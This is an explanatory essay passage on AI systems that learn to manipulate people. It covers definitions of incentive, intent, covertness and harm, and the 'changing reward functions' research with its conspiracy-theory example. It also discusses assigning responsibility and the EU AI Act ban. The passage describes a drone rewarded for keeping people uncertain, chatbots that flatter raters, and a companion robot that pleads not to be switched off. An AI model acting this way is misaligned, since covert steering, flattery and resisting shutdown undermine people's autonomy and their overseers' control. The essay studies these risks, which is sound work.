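*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, but doesn't settle on a definition. It looks at manipulation that a system learns without its designers wanting it to.

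A system has an *incentive* to change a person if doing so would increase its reward. One way to check is to draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the robot's actions to its reward that runs through the person. For a merging car, today's merge affects the driver's response rule, which affects whether she yields next month, which affects the car's reward. The path exists for any car whose reward includes later merges, whether or not its planner represents her rule. But a system with an incentive may never act on it. For example, a car that loses time when people push in has an incentive to teach them patience, but the cautious car taught people to push in.

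*Intent*, in this sense, means that the system's behaviour looks like the product of planning towards an objective. Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that they are making no claim about a machine's moral status. They discuss several tests, and two of these give different answers for machines that researchers have already tried on people:

- One test, by the legal scholar Hal Ashton, finds intent if the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it.
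- Another asks whether the system would have changed its behaviour if its actions had affected the world differently.

The unified planner of Sagheb and colleagues passes both tests, since it predicts how a driver's rule will change and would merge differently in front of a driver with another rule. Chasnov and colleagues' third machine adjusted its own rule a little at a time and kept whatever lowered its cost. It predicted nothing, so it fails Ashton's test, but it passes the other because it would have ended up with a different rule if people had responded differently. It still moved people close to the point where its own cost was lowest. If a company were responsible only for changes its robot predicted, it could avoid responsibility by using a cruder learning method.

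*Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows what the system is doing, it is persuading her if she agrees and coercing her if she doesn't. By this standard, Cooper and colleagues' punishing car was coercive, since it left people only one sensible option. Yet most of them called its driving fair, perhaps because it enforced a right of way they already accepted.

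The drone is more plausibly manipulative. People can see that it behaves erratically, but not that it is rewarded for keeping them uncertain. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That definition suggests testing for manipulation by publishing the robot's objective and seeing whether its influence continues. The influence of Soni and Fox's vehicle would probably persist, but the drone's probably would not.

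However, covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls it a good proxy but warns against linking the two too closely. For example, a companion robot that openly pleads with its owner not to switch it off still influences her through her feelings more than her judgement.

*Harm* is the hardest of the four to define. One definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite compares how well off the person is with how well off she would have been without the action, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for a pupil.

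Whether a robot planned to change people's habits is therefore a poor guide to whether they should object. The table-carrying robot planned its insistence to raise its own reward and probably helped its partners, while the cautious car may have made the road more dangerous without planning to.

The contrast between manipulation and side effects is also less sharp than this view assumes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe their subject as negative side effects on people's mental states. Whether a change is a side effect depends on whose objective we consider. Xie and colleagues' air hockey robot learned to draw shots to one side because its reward was summed over many encounters, and for the robot this was a means of scoring. If a car learned to influence drivers in the same way, from a reward its engineers had written only to make merging smooth, the drivers' new habits would be a side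 effect for the engineers.

### Changes the person would reject

Someone who asks a robot to get her exercising more wants it to change her habits. A rule that counts a changed habit as a side effect only if she would reject the change allows such requests. The rule also explains why the table-carrying robot seems harmless.

According to *Responsible Personalisation*, influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. The robot that gave way to stubborn partners met the last condition, unlike the version that always insisted.

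Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges*, use an older distinction that fits these two robots. Weak paternalism steers a person towards what she would have chosen with better information, while strong paternalism overrides a choice she has made freely, as a law requiring motorcycle helmets does. Their paper is about nudges, which are subtle attempts to shape behaviour without legal force, such as designing a cash machine to return the card before the money so that customers don't forget the card.

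The person whose habit changes may not be the one who suffers. If we consulted only the commuter, we would excuse the cautious car and might condemn a car that taught her to wait her turn.

Borenstein and Arkin discuss the reverse case, in which a robot nudges its user for someone else's benefit. It might tap a parent on the shoulder because a child has sat alone in front of the television for hours. They point out that such a nudge goes beyond paternalism, which concerns the user's own good, and that the parent may well resent it.

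The other difficulty is that a changed person may approve of the change because it has changed her.

### Which version of her should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the planning models described earlier by adding a "cognitive state", θ, to the situation. It stands for anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens to her, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another. A policy π influences her if it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ could take, compared with a policy of doing nothing:

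$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi) \;\neq\; \mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This definition includes the cautious car's effect on drivers because, unlike Sagheb and colleagues' definition, it does not require the system to benefit.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would now rate each showing at −100, but he would rate each at +100 once he became a conspiracy theorist. Over three showings, the ratings he gives at the time are −100, +100 and +100, so a system that maximises their total will convert him. No policy is best for both the present Bob, who wants the system never to show him such material, and the converted Bob, who always wants to see it.

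We can't tell from Bob's ratings whether his earlier or later self is right. Suppose a patient hates her exercises until a rehabilitation robot coaxes her through the first week, and loves them afterwards. Her ratings could be identical to Bob's, and most people would side with her later self.

The researchers compared eight answers to the question of who should judge:

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
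|---|---|
| The person as she is at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person she is at the end | The system may do anything to her, provided that she ends up approving |
| The person she was at the start | The system holds her to old wishes, even if she would have outgrown them |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system cannot aim to help her improve beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
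| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her changes as it would have been | In most of the examples, the system may only do nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still influence her |
| One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still move her away from that version |
| Every version she could become, each of which must be no worse off than if the system did nothing | Often, only doing nothing qualifies |

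Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using the person's judgement at each moment. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come close to using her judgement at the end, which may help explain why some of them flatter.

A system judged by a person's initial wishes can even push her away from those wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and remain one, even though he rates every later moment at −10.

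Planning only one step ahead seems safer because many kinds of influence take time to produce a reward, but it also misses long-run harms. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a version of the first point for a simple case in which a system can permanently move a person from one reward function to another. If the average reward after the move is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the move. A system with a short horizon can miss, for example, that clickbait raises engagement today but makes users distrust its recommendations later. The Stackelberg car lost its influence over drivers in much the same way.

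The last answer in the table is the strictest. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\!\left[\sum_t R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

and then, among the policies that pass, one that no other improves on for some version of her without making another worse off. It would protect Bob. It might also stop the table-carrying robot, because θ includes beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks that her way of turning the table is better may rate the robot's insistence as a loss, and one objecting version is enough for a veto.

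The researchers conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make a contestable judgement about which influence is legitimate. They remain fairly optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they would like to change and afterwards whether they approve. For example, a social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month. The same approach could work for a robot at home, though companies have an interest in ignoring some of the answers. It would not help much on a motorway, where the commuter might ask for cars that always let her through.

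The table below covers the four robots under the three views that count some changes. It omits the free-choice view because, under that view, nobody ever owes anything.

| Robot | Could its makers foresee the change? | Did the robot plan it for its own reward? | Would the person object? | Would others object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-carrying robot | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if its way is really better | No |
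| Car that teaches drivers to yield | Yes | Yes | It depends on the method | Perhaps the drivers stuck behind her |
| Drone that keeps people unsure | Yes | Yes | Probably, if she knew its reward | Probably not |
| Cautious car that teaches people to push ahead | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes, the drivers she refuses to let in |

How the car teaches drivers to yield matters because, in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust*, people mostly accepted the punishing car but distrusted the unpredictable one. Of the three tests, only foreseeability covers all four robots. It is the best test of who has to explain the change, and the other columns help determine whether the explanation is good enough.

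### Who has to answer

A robot can change people's habits, but it cannot explain itself, pay compensation or decide to do better. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that describing a system as having intent does not absolve its designers, who remain responsible for its safety even when it acts in ways they did not predict.

Designers make the choices that matter most, such as the penalty that made the shared-autonomy arm give way and the reward that made the experimental cars hold drivers back. The company that runs the robots has different duties because it chooses the software version, keeps the records and can withdraw a design that is making people ruder.

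The robot's developer and its provider may be different firms. *Responsible Personalisation* lists the developer, the provider, an engineering team and a user who changed the settings as parties who might be to blame, and notes that blame is even harder to assign when one robot contains AI systems from several manufacturers. In its example, a robot gives memory exercises to older people, and the developers, clinicians and caregivers explicitly divide the responsibilities and keep logs for auditors.

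The same work explains why companies should not rely on their own success measures to detect manipulation. If a robot's objective is engagement, a manipulated user counts as a success. Similarly, a car company that counted only completed merges would record a success even when the merge frightened another driver.

Regulators are needed to address effects that no single company can see or has reason to disclose. Self-driving cars from two companies may together wear out a driver's patience when neither company's cars would have done so alone. Outside researchers struggle to examine possibly manipulative systems because the owners have no obvious incentive to give them access. A regulator could require records of how people drove before the cars arrived.

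Borenstein and Arkin ask how much control a user should have over a robot's nudges, and describe three designs. Under "opt in", the robot nudges the user only if she has chosen it. Under "opt out", it nudges her until she changes the setting. This works because most people keep the default, but they may feel that the machine controls them. Under "no way out", she cannot turn the nudging off, just as drivers cannot turn off the speed limiters in some cars. She can avoid it only by not buying or using the robot.

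The commuter doesn't have even that escape. She never bought the automated car and can't change its settings, so every influence it has on her is of the "no way out" kind. The passenger can't consent for her, because the passenger wants a quick merge. Borenstein and Arkin leave open whether a robot's foremost duty is to its owner or to society. For cars on public roads, that duty can't be to the owner alone, which is an argument for public approval of how the cars influence other drivers.

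According to Borenstein and Arkin, the codes of the main computing and engineering societies don't say whether manipulating a user's behaviour is appropriate, except perhaps where the user's safety is at stake. Aarhus University's *Ethical Nudging of Users While They Interact with Robots* mentions in a biographical note that the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has had a committee working on a standard for ethically driven nudging by robots.

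Responsibility also continues after the robot changes or disappears. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that people who have come to leave decisions to a robot may lose ability or confidence once it is gone, so the robot's makers should plan for that from the start. Similarly, a company that has spent years teaching drivers that its cars always give way should announce that a new version will take its turn, and introduce the change gradually.

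### What Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, and the European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits selling, putting into service or using a system that deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. Both the maker and the operator can therefore break the ban.

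The article also requires that the system appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. All the conditions must hold at once, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* states that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the Act's final text, reconciles the two by looking for purpose in the system's behaviour, as a systematic pattern rather than an accident. On that reading, a planner could be purposefully manipulative even if no engineer wanted it to be.

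The ban does not apply to most of the robots described here, for several reasons. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Act does not apply to research, or to testing before a system reaches the market, unless the tests take place in the real world, so a laboratory drone study would be exempt but a trial on public roads would not. As adopted in 2024, the Act also leaves AI safety components in cars and some drones mainly to separate vehicle and aviation rules, so Article 5 may not apply to a car's driving software.

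Even without those exemptions, the ban would not cover the table-carrying robot, because the robot harms nobody. A car that taught drivers to yield by timing its merges might count as manipulative, but a delay of a few seconds is not significant harm. The entropy reward comes closest to being banned, since it works by keeping people from making an informed decision. If a tense driver braked hard and was hit from behind, the harm could also be significant, and a company with several such crashes in its records would struggle to argue that another was unlikely.

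The cautious car is the least likely to fall under the ban, because it doesn't use a technique on anyone. If drivers who have learned from it to push ahead begin to hurt people, regulators will have to address the problem through the rules for approving vehicles.
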